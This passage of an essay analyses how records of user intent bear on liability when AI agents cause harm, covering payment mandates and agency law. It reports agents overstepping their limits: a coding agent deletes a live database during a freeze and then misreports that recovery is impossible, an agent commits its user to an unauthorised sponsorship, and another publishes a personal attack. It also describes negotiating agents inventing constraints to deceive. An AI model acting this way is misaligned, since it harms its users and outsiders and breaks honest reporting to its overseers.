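# Recorded user intent as evidence in allocating liability for harm by AI agents

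## What an intent record is and which questions it can help answer

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. An intent record is any record, made before the agent acts, of what its user asked for, permitted, forbade or approved. When a delegated task ends in a loss, this record is obvious evidence, and companies that sell agents have a reason to keep it because it may help them argue that the user should bear the loss. The strength of that argument depends on the legal question in dispute, who wrote the record and how detailed it is.

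Ordinary online shopping hardly needed an intent record. Fourez (2026), writing for the card company Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says that a tap of the card or a click on "buy" used to show every party what the customer had chosen. A customer who delegates to an AI agent gives it an instruction instead, and the agent makes the purchase later, through steps the customer may never see.

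The user is the person or firm whose instruction the agent carries out. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer offers the agent to users or runs it in its own business. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as a merchant who sells to it or a stranger whose data it mishandles. One company often develops and deploys the same agent. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) observes that a person who runs an agent on a home computer is provider, deployer and overseer at once.

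### One task, from instruction to harm

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a proposal for applying American tort law to agents, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". It splits such a task into stages. At time t0 the user gives the instruction. At t1 the agent breaks it into subgoals, such as searching the airlines, comparing fares and paying. From t2 to tn the agent uses its tools, evaluates the results and sometimes revises the subgoals.

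Suppose the agent works out that the conference is in Lisbon and shows the user a summary: one return ticket, Monday to Thursday, at most $400. The user clicks "approve". The agent finds a $380 fare on a discount site that requires a scan of the passenger's passport. It has access to the user's document folder, picks a file that contains a colleague's passport as well as the user's, uploads it and pays. The site leaks the file, and a thief takes out a loan in the colleague's name.

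The intent record here consists of the instruction at t0 and the click on the summary. The activity log begins at t1 and records what the agent then did, including the searches, the choice of file, the upload and the payment. Companies often store both together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines the activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, and the user's prompts are among the inputs. The two records therefore differ in content and timing, wherever they are stored. An approval halfway through a long task is an intent record for the step that follows it, even if hundreds of logged actions come before it.

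An intent record and an activity log cannot replace each other. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed permission records, starts with an auditor who receives a signed statement that an agent had permission to edit a file. The signature can establish the permission, but not that the edit took place if the auditor has no reason to trust the computer on which the agent ran. An activity log alone would show the passport upload, but not whether the user had wanted it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that connects the initiating request, the scope of permission and the tool call. Outsiders affected by an action would get a restricted view of this record: the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. The colleague in the Lisbon case would need all four.

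A statement logged before an agent acts is not necessarily a record of what the user wanted. In the draft standard *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that an agent log a declaration before every action, with its goal, its reasoning and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Sato argues that intent committed in advance is not open to rebuttal, unlike intent that investigators reconstruct afterwards. Logging in advance does settle what the declaration said and when it was made. But the declaration is the agent's own output, so an agent that has misread its user will log the misreading. The entry "Uploading passport, as the booking requires" could accurately describe what the agent was doing and why, but it would not be evidence that the user approved the upload.

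### Four kinds of intent record

The simplest kind of intent record is the user's own words, typed or spoken. The developer or deployer usually keeps them, but not always for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A dispute can take longer than 30 days to reach a lawyer. Users' wording also tends to be loose. A request for a "concise summary" is more open to interpretation than a request for a three-sentence one, and "cheapest flight" leaves open whether the user would accept a site that requires passport scans.

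An agent's restatement of the request fills such gaps. The first version of AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, had a "Prompt Playback" field for the agent's understanding of the user's prompt. Before buying in the user's absence, the agent had to repeat back what it understood the purchase to be. The deployer will normally keep the restatement with the rest of the conversation. It is more specific than the instruction (Lisbon, Monday to Thursday, $400), but the extra detail is the agent's guess until the user reads it and agrees. If the user never reads it, it is evidence of little more than how the agent interpreted the request.

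A mandate is a digitally signed intent record that a merchant or payment company can check before acting. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent assembles the contents and the user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code rather than a language model. The user approves either one exact purchase or limits within which the agent may buy. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent stores the mandate and later presents it to whoever needs proof. Merchants and payment companies can then produce the mandates they received, so the evidence does not depend on one party's files. The signature protects the text against later changes, but the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wanted, which is the step where an error such as the wrong city or week would occur.

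A click on an approval prompt, the agent's request for permission before a particular step, records less of the user's own expression than any other intent record. The developer designs the prompt, the agent fills in the step, and the user answers yes or no. If anyone keeps a record of the answer, it is the deployer. A prompt may cover a single payment, or it may switch on an autonomous mode that covers everything afterwards. Approving an autonomous mode is close to clickwrap, in which a user accepts contract terms by clicking a button or ticking a box. Logs can also miss clicks. Ezell and colleagues note that the log of a browser-operating agent may not reveal whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

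Of these, only the instruction is in the user's own words. The agent or its developer drafts the restatement, the mandate and the prompt, and the user only assents to them. Yao notes that the developer or deployer most likely to face a claim also controls the main evidence, and proposes that courts draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that evidence a party lost or withheld would have hurt that party. On a home computer, the user has this conflict of interest instead. Zhang built a log for personal machines that an agent cannot alter, but a user with full administrator rights could still rewrite it, and Zhang leaves that threat to future work.

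### What courts use intent for

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent is a tool legal institutions use to allocate responsibility, and that courts infer it from conduct or impute it to companies, which have no minds. On this functional account, the law has never treated intent as what the word suggests, a fact about someone's mind that no file could capture.

Contract law uses intent to separate binding commitments from mere talk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, for example, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because what counted was the meaning his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Criminal law uses intent to allocate blame, on a scale from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, intent leads to heavier liability, and a person can count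 as intending a harm they never desired if they knew with substantial certainty that it would follow.

An intent record can be useful evidence because nobody has to prove what went on in the user's head. For the same reason, it carries different weight in different disputes. A contract requires very little evidence of intent. American statutes recognize contracts that automated systems form without human review, and Gervais and Nay locate the necessary intent in the decision to deploy the system. To show that the user of a trading agent meant to manipulate a market, a prosecutor would need far more than proof that the user had switched it on.

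### Four legal questions and one record

A court may have to decide whether the agent had authority to bind the user. Actual authority arises from what the user told the agent, as the agent reasonably understood it, while apparent authority arises from what the user led a third party to reasonably believe.

A court may have to decide whether the user consented to the risk. A person who knowingly accepts a risk can lose the right to claim for the resulting harm, but cannot give up someone else's claim.

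In a claim against the developer, the issue may be whether the product was defective. To decide whether a design is defective, American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

When several parties contributed to the harm, the court has to divide the fault among them. Under comparative fault, each party bears the loss in proportion to its fault.

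In the Lisbon example, suppose the user refuses to pay the $380. If a receipt confirms that the agent bought a return ticket for those days within the limit, the approved summary settles the dispute, because it shows that the agent had authority and so the user owes the money. Now suppose the colleague sues the developer, arguing that an agent with access to private documents should ask before it sends a passport to an unknown site. The summary does not bear on that claim. The relevant evidence is the design of the agent's permissions, the developer's test results and the burden of an extra confirmation step. The summary also does not help establish consent to the risk, because it never mentioned passports.

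A broader approval would help the developer somewhat. Yao accepts that a user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, or may even have assumed the risk, if the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the danger. But in Yao's view, an agent that treats blanket permission as covering legally consequential acts is still defective unless it gave specific warnings, had narrower permissions or asked for confirmation again before such acts. An approval prompt that was too vague to warn anyone can therefore become evidence against the company that wrote it.

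Scholars disagree about whether a vague instruction increases or reduces the user's liability. Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who delegates broad discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it, in tort as well as in contract, so a broader mandate means more exposure. Yao starts from the control test, under which someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. On Yao's view, a user who endorses a goal does not approve whatever means the agent chooses. "Book the cheapest flight" would count against the user under Gervais and Nay's theory and in the user's favour under Yao's. They disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. Gervais and Nay write largely about firms that deploy agents to negotiate or set prices and are well placed to learn what those agents do, whereas Yao's typical user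 is an individual with a simple request. Yao's reading seems fairer for that individual, though Yao presents it as a proposal that still needs testing against court decisions.

Yao would sort cases by having courts ask four questions about the harmful step: whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's declared scope and permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by affecting a third party. Courts can answer the first question and part of the third from the intent record, but they need the activity log for most of the rest. For the passport upload, the answer to all four is probably yes. The upload would then count as a means the agent chose to pursue a goal the user had authorized, and attention would turn to the agent's lack of a confirmation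 step.

### Authorizing a task and intending its result

Legal liability concerns who must pay or face a sanction, while moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, given what they knew, chose and could have prevented. The user in the example owes $380 without having done anything wrong, and Gervais and Nay note that agency law routinely binds principals to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. Conversely, a user who had twice watched the agent upload the wrong file and let it run again for convenience would owe the colleague at least an apology, whatever a court decided.

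An intent record can show that a user authorized a task without showing that the user intended the outcome, and much of the confusion about these records comes from treating the two as the same. In an experiment, Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in 100 simulated sessions. One was instructed to minimize cost, maximize flexibility and secure access to the source code, and the other to maximize revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a script. The agents invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their objectives. The setting was artificial, and Gervais and Nay call the deception consistent without giving a rate, so the result doesn't indicate how often deployed agents lie. It does show that an instruction to bargain can lead to deception that nobody requested. An intent record from those sessions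 would prove authority to negotiate but would not show any wish to deceive. Agency law would still generally hold the principal liable for misrepresentations within the scope of the agent's authority.

Authorizing an action can be blameworthy if the user knew of the risk. A person is reckless who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay apply that test mainly to developers and deployers who release agents into fields such as finance or healthcare while aware that the agents may behave unpredictably. The test could also apply to users, in which case an intent record may matter a good deal. If the user approved the upload after a warning that the file contained another person's passport, the click is strong evidence of awareness, although the user may not have read the warning. A bare instruction to book a flight is not evidence of that awareness. Evidence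 of what the developer knew, such as test results and reports of earlier incidents, is in the developer's own files.

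## Signed payment mandates from Google and Mastercard

Google announced its protocol for signed mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), on 16 September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now covers version 0.2. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords.

The protocol handles both purchases that a user approves one at a time and purchases that an agent makes later, while the user is away. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, allows only the first kind. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects that restriction to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase does little more than speed up checkout.

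### Hashes, signatures and whose key it is

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit of a price gives a different one. To sign a document, software combines its hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A valid signature does not show that a person read or understood the text.

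A "user-signed" mandate is not always signed with the user's own key. Under one arrangement AP2 allows, an issuer independent of the agent gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface (the approval screen that runs without a language model) uses that credential to sign. Under the other, the company that provides the agent shows the mandate on its own screen, collects the user's approval and signs with its own key, which it must prevent the agent from accessing. That signature proves only that the company's system recorded an approval, so everyone has to trust the company that the user gave it. Yao's concern about logs held by a likely defendant applies here too.

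### Roles and mandates in version 0.2

AP2 divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds products, assembles the cart and makes the purchase. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and decides whether to release them. The merchant sells the goods, the merchant payment processor handles the payment, and the trusted surface obtains the user's approval. One company may play several or all of these roles. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so every check has to run in ordinary deterministic code, even if a language model does everything else in that role.

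These parties exchange two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and any card network involved. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a document signed by the merchant that lists the items, price and terms. If someone attaches an approved payment to a different cart, the hashes will not match. The payment companies can check this without seeing the cart, and the merchant's signature must include a random element so that the companies cannot work out the contents by hashing likely carts.

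A mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one exact transaction. An open mandate sets constraints that a later transaction must satisfy, and includes the public key of the agent that may use it.

### Approving a purchase item by item

When the user is present, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* run as follows:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
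2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the user's identity (with a fingerprint, say), obtains consent and signs.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and creates a payment token.
5. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
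6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

This is good evidence that the user had the actual item and price on the screen, but an ordinary online shop already has evidence nearly as good. AP2 notes that a traditional checkout page can often replace the whole sequence, because the user approves the finished purchase either way.

### Buying later under constraints

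Mandates add more when the user leaves before the purchase. The agent drafts open mandates, the user approves them on the trusted surface, and the agent then shops alone. In the sample data in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate*, the open mandates permit one pair of gold limited-edition sneakers from one named merchant for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. It drafts closed mandates for that purchase, approves them by signing with its own key, and presents them together with the open mandates, in which the user approved only the limits.

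| Party | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | The signatures, the hash of its own checkout, and whether the seller and items satisfy the constraints |
| Credential provider and card network | Payment mandate | The signatures, and whether the amount, payee and other payment details satisfy the constraints |
| Merchant payment processor | Payment token | Whether the token is valid for this particular checkout |

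A verifier that does not recognize a constraint must treat it as failed. The merchant or the credential provider can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, a rule meant to prevent duplicate purchases.

None of these parties compares the constraints with what the user originally typed. AP2 deliberately keeps the conversation private, which is reasonable because a merchant doesn't need to read it, but this means the checks start from the agent's version of the request.

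### Receipts and the checks in a dispute

After accepting or rejecting a mandate, the merchant returns a signed checkout receipt, with an order number if the purchase succeeded. The payment processor returns a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate.

If someone later contests the purchase, a reviewer repeats the merchant's checks and independently recalculates the checkout hash. The reviewer then checks the payment mandate against that hash and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, under AP2, the mandates count as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That wording slightly overstates the evidence when the purchase was made in the user's absence, because the user saw the open mandate but not the final cart.

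The merchant and the agent can both produce the checkout mandate, and the credential provider, network, processor and agent can all produce the payment mandate. Version 0.2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the mandates, how to retrieve them, or how an adjudicator should use them.

### What the first version said about losses

Google's first version covered disputes in more detail. It had a cart mandate for purchases made with the user present, an intent mandate for those made while the user was away, and a payment mandate that showed the card network and the issuer (the bank behind the card) that an agent was involved. Under its principles, the user, the merchant or the issuer should nearly always be accountable. An AI agent should be accountable only if a "load bearing decision" it made was wrong, for example after a fraudster took it over. The principles did not list the company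 that built the agent, but "the agent" presumably meant that company, since software cannot pay damages.

The first version also had a table of six scenarios, introduced as an outline of how liability "could be allocated". For each scenario, the table described what went wrong and named the key evidence, but it did not assign liability to anyone. In two of the scenarios, the agent picks the wrong item, such as blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the cart with the blue shoes, the evidence was the signed cart. If the agent bought something that violated the signed intent mandate, the evidence was the discrepancy between the two. The other four scenarios were a customer who falsely claims fraud, a merchant who never ships, a hijacked account and an attacker who alters the order in transit.

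The first version of AP2 left liability to each payment network's own contracts and described its table as a guide, though a reader could guess that the user pays for blue shoes they approved and someone else pays for a purchase outside the mandate. Version 0.2 omits both the table and the principles, but this changes less than it seems to, because the first version never assigned a loss to anyone. The overview in version 0.2 keeps the more modest aim that AP2 should supply evidence to help payment networks establish liability rules.

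### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard launched *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which it developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. VI is a draft specification for a chain of signed credentials meant to show that an agent's actions stayed within the scope a human delegated.

The chain has three layers. In the identity layer, according to Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs a credential that links a consumer to a payment card and lasts about a year. In the intent layer, the user signs an authorization with constraints, such as limits on the amount. The third layer belongs to the agent. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes the chain as running from issuer to user to agent. A bank can trace a purchase from the agent back to the user's limits, and then to the issuer's confirmation of the user's identity. Fourez describes the contents as identity,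 intent and action in a single record. Each party sees only the portion it needs.

Mastercard and Google have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls AP2 the mandate and coordination layer and Verifiable Intent the evidence layer. AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how they prove it. In practice the two layers overlap, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. Verifiable Intent seems to add most at the start of the chain, where an issuer can vouch for the user's identity more credibly than the agent's own provider because it has no stake in how well the agent shops.

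Pico objects that proving an agent was authorized does not prove that it deserves trust. Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, but the objection also holds for AP2.

### A $5,000 vacation that passes every check

Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorized and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the trip is not what the user wanted.

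Wagman does not say what the mandates contained, so this example assumes the agent works under AP2 and searches before it asks for approval. The standard check on items does not allow one open checkout mandate to cover several checkouts, so the agent drafts one pair of mandates for the flights, with a $3,000 limit, and another for the hotel, with a $2,000 limit. Each pair names a seller and lists acceptable items. The user approves both pairs and goes to work.

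| What goes wrong | Closest standard constraint | Why the purchase passes |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | List of acceptable items | The agent listed flights for that weekend |
| Nonrefundable fares | None | No standard constraint covers refund terms |
| Hotel far from the beach | List of acceptable items | The hotel is on the list, and nobody checks its location |
| No checked bags | List of acceptable items | The ticket keeps the same product number |

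The user might have caught the wrong weekend on the approval screen, but only if the item's title included the flight date, because AP2's standard entry for an item consists of a product number and a title. AP2 also has a date constraint for payments, but it only limits when the payment is made.

In a dispute, the hashes match, the receipts match and the total is within budget. The airline's signed checkout may state that the fare is nonrefundable, which would prove that the agent accepted those terms, but not that the user would have. The case also fits neither of the two wrong-item scenarios in AP2's first version, because the user never approved the final cart and the agent never violated the signed mandate. That version expected an adjudicator to decide whether the user had approved the cart and whether the merchant had delivered, and neither question addresses the agent's judgment.

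A better mandate would have caught some of this. If the agent had listed the bags as a separate required item, a checkout without them would have failed. AP2 also lets anyone add a new type of constraint by defining its name, data format and evaluation method. "Refundable fares only" would be easy to define and a maximum distance from the beach is feasible, but it is hard to see how anyone would write a method for evaluating "somewhere my parents will enjoy".

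Wagman wants mandates to record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for checking back, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2's treatment of unknown constraints provides a safe default, because an airline whose system could not interpret the refund rule would have to refuse the order or bring the user back. Users would be interrupted more often, which merchants may not welcome. In an example from AP2's first version, a user authorizes $1,000 for two concert tickets close to the stage, and the merchant has three kinds of seat that qualify. The merchant may ask the user to choose or may supply the cheapest. AP2 expected merchants to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers in making that choice.

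As for who pays, Wagman names five candidates:

- the user, for an unclear request
- the agent's provider, for a model that misunderstood the request
- the merchant, for an agent that negotiated the user into a poorer deal
- the platform, for the order in which it presented the choices
- the payment company, for carrying out the payment

There is no rule for choosing among them, though card disputes may offer some remedy, and banks' terms and payment law address the question separately. Wagman suggests allocating liability in advance, for example by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply. For the wrong weekend, that is probably the agent's provider, which could show the dates in large type on the approval screen. For the missing bags, it may be the airline, whose agent proposed the change. A mandate would help to establish what happened in either case, but it does not contain the facts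 about the provider's and airline's systems that are needed to choose between them.

### What "non-repudiable" proof leaves open

In its documentation, Google promises "non-repudiable proof of intent" as an answer to agents' errors and hallucinations. In cryptography, non-repudiation means that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed. It links a key to a text, and inferring what the user wanted from that link takes further steps, each of which can fail.

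The agent drafts the mandate's text. For a purchase made in the user's absence, it drafts the limits and later chooses the item, so a single misreading can affect both. The verifiers then compare the purchase with the agent's own account of the task, and the two match. *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a direct flight to Denver International for a user who meant a regional airport. The only independent check is the user's look at the approval screen, and whether a tap on that screen amounts to informed consent is a separate question. The same source advises treating the wording of mandates as part of the user interface rather than as an internal technical detail.

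As one remedy, Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's original request with the structured version the user approves, so that investigators can compare them. This would make the record fairer, but also riskier for the provider. If the user typed "the last weekend in June" and the mandate lists flights for the first weekend, the agent plainly made the error, even though the user signed the mandate.

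The constraints also cover only part of what a user wants. Version 0.2 defines two for the checkout (permitted merchants and permitted items) and eight for the payment, including the amount, the payee, the card and the total budget. These are mostly things that payment systems can already compare. A purchase fails only if it breaks a stated constraint, so the agent may do anything the mandate does not rule out. People, however, tend to leave obvious limits unsaid when they give instructions.

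A permission can also remain valid after the user gives a newer instruction that conflicts with it. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it", and the agent buys one. Weeks earlier, the user had given the application standing access to the shop, and that access still works. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

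AP2 handles this case better than ordinary account access does. A merchant that follows the protocol cannot complete the sale without a checkout mandate, and a search-only task would not produce one. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The problem returns with repeat purchases, because a payment mandate can permit, for instance, one payment a month for up to twelve months. Suppose a user signs such a mandate for coffee in January and tells the agent in March to stop. If the agent ignores the instruction and the open mandates have not expired, the April order will still pass the protocol's checks. The standard mandates have fields for creation and expiry times but none to record that the user has withdrawn consent. The agent also chooses which mandate to present, and the specification lets the agent's developer decide how it chooses.

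Luitel proposes giving every task its own reference number, linking that number to a rule the user approved for the task, and having the retailer check the rule at checkout. A rule against buying would then stop the sale, regardless of any access the application had been given earlier. The retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider would all store the same number, so an investigator could match their records afterwards. Luitel considers that AP2 supplies some of these elements but does not determine who bears the loss.

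### Whether a narrower dispute is a gain

The designers can reply that they never needed to know what the user was thinking. Fourez argues that when a purchase goes wrong, everyone needs "facts — not guesswork". Kaushik lists the facts that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators look for: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates provide fairly good evidence of all three. They greatly weaken the case of a customer who approved a cart and later claims fraud, or of a merchant who charges for something else. If an agent exceeds its budget, the mandate helps the user, who would otherwise have to prove a limit set in a private conversation.

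Signed mandates are useful even in the vacation example, because they remove disputes about forged orders and altered prices and let people argue about the weekend itself. But they help merchants more than users. A merchant can produce a signed document when a customer contests a charge, while a user who got the wrong trip has to contest a record in which everything checks out. An adjudicator who took "non-repudiable" at face value might not look beyond that record.

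IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft submitted to that internet standards body, proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for disputes between agents over transactions that already have cryptographic proof. It assumes that proof of what an agent did does not establish that the actions satisfied the user's mandate, so disputes shift to how the mandate should be interpreted. In support, the draft cites Kleros, a decentralized arbitration service where about 40% of cases concern an ambiguous specification rather than whether something happened. According to the draft, platforms such as eBay and Upwork can resolve between 60% and 95% of disputes automatically. These figures are only a rough guide to agents because they come from services built for transactions between people.

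ADRP would separate disputes that code can settle, which it puts in a "cryptographic class", from those that need judgment. A mismatched hash or a broken spending limit would presumably belong in the cryptographic class, while a purchase for the wrong weekend would need judgment. The design also includes a store of signed rulings, indexed by the template of the disputed cart mandate, so that later cases with the same template could draw on earlier ones. These rulings could also matter for developers, because an agent is likely to reuse its templates across many users. If hundreds of users had approved the same wording and received the same wrong purchase, the rulings would be evidence of a flaw in the product's design.

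## Agents that went beyond their instructions

Payment mandates cover only a small part of what agents do. An agent can send an email, change a database or publish an article without presenting a mandate, and then the only record of intent is what its user typed. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 involved such records, and each user had given the agent a different amount of freedom.

### Davos, Replit and the attack on Scott Shambaugh

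Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

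In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a service for building and hosting applications. He reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives after he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

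Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, after the project rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, the agent wrote and published an article attacking him personally. The agent ran on a setup like OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that work continuously and send messages on their user's behalf. Its operator reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and blog on its own, gave it few prompts, and did not review the article. Shambaugh later reported that the file defining the agent's personality encouraged it to hold strong opinions and push back against people.

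| Incident | What the user had asked for or forbidden | What the agent did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos | A speaking slot or meetings, with no mention of spending | Agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship | The user, or the organizer if nobody pays |
| Replit | No changes during a freeze | Deleted a live database | The user |
| Shambaugh | Broad freedom to contribute code, reply and blog | Published a personal attack | A stranger |

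These are press and first-hand reports that no court has tested. Taken at face value, they suggest that users are least responsible when they forbade the action and most responsible when they gave the agent full discretion. That is roughly right for dividing responsibility between the user and the developer, but it is a poor guide to claims by outsiders, who normally never see the instruction.

### How a representative binds a principal

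The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, extends actual authority to steps necessary or incidental to the task. If Heyneman had asked a human assistant to arrange a speaking slot, the assistant would have had authority to send emails and propose dates, but would have struggled to show that they reasonably believed he wanted a 24,000-franc sponsorship.

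Apparent authority requires that something the principal did led the third party to believe the agent was authorized. Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately caps each order at $500. A supplier who has never heard of the cap can enforce an order for $700, because the manager's job title made the order look normal. The company may discipline the manager but still has to pay. Even a carefully recorded private instruction therefore gives the company little protection against an outsider who had no reason to suspect it.

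A payment mandate has a legal function besides proof. A merchant that receives a mandate with a $200 limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $300, whereas a limit stated only in the user's private chat with the agent does not affect what the merchant believes.

A principal who was not bound by a deal can still ratify it, which means approving it afterwards, either in words or through conduct such as knowingly keeping the benefits. The principal must know the material facts and must accept the whole transaction or none of it. Heyneman's payment of nearly 4,000 euros therefore looks more like a new, smaller bargain than ratification of the sponsorship. The organizer would have had a better argument for ratification if Heyneman had used a sponsor's privileges in Davos. Ratification can make the record of the user's original intent irrelevant, because a user who reads the agent's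 summary of a purchase and keeps the goods has approved the purchase afterwards.

When a human representative wrongly claims to have authority and the principal does not ratify the act, the third party can normally sue the representative. An AI agent has no money to pay a judgment, so a court would have to extend this rule to the developer or deployer for the third party to have a similar remedy.

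The scope-of-employment rule applies mainly to torts. An employer is liable for harm an employee wrongfully causes while doing assigned work or otherwise acting under the employer's control. The employer is not liable on this basis if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct and did not intend it to serve the employer in any way. An act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer prohibited it. For example, if a delivery driver speeds between deliveries despite the employer's ban and hits a cyclist, the employer will usually have to compensate the cyclist.

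All of these rules assume that the representative is a person. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, only an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other instrument that malfunctions. In a contract dispute, treating the agent as a tool is more likely to hurt the user than to help, because a user such as Heyneman, who could disown a human assistant who had exceeded their authority, would find it harder to disown messages from their own machine.

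Gervais and Nay agree that AI systems are not legal persons, but call them "non-personal agents" and would attribute their conduct to human principals through agency law and the rules on electronic contracts. This approach leaves more room than the tool view does for arguments about the limits of authority. The Restatement's commentary described the programs of its time, so courts may find it less persuasive for software that can negotiate.

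### Statutes on contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has enacted. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, as in Davos, so Heyneman could not get out of the deal merely because he was asleep.

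Section 14 establishes only that such a contract *may* exist. It leaves the terms to the rest of contract law and does not determine whether an agent that ignores its instructions binds its user. Under the official comments, though, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters had in mind programs that operate within preset limits, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

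Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction, provided that the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error and the individual reports it promptly. The rule suits a customer who orders 100 lamps instead of 10 from an automated shop, but it was not designed for a user whose own agent misread a request.

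In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Attribution does not depend on the user's instructions, so a user cannot avoid it by showing that the agent disobeyed them.

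The Model Law then makes an exception for unexpected actions, under which the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Heyneman's request for meetings would be useful evidence on the first condition, but of little use on the second unless the Swiss businessman had seen it. The negotiation itself would be better evidence on the second, because it might show that he knew he was dealing with software or that the offer was strangely generous for someone who had asked only for meetings.

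### Yao's three types of interaction

The rules on authority concern the user and the third party. Yao focuses more on dividing fault between the user and the developer, and starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. For Bratman, people act jointly when, among other conditions, they intend to do something together, their individual plans fit together, and each responds to what the other does. Yao does not think AI agents satisfy these conditions. But agents behave enough like cooperative partners that people trust them and check them less, which can lead to harm when an agent stops behaving like one.

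Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

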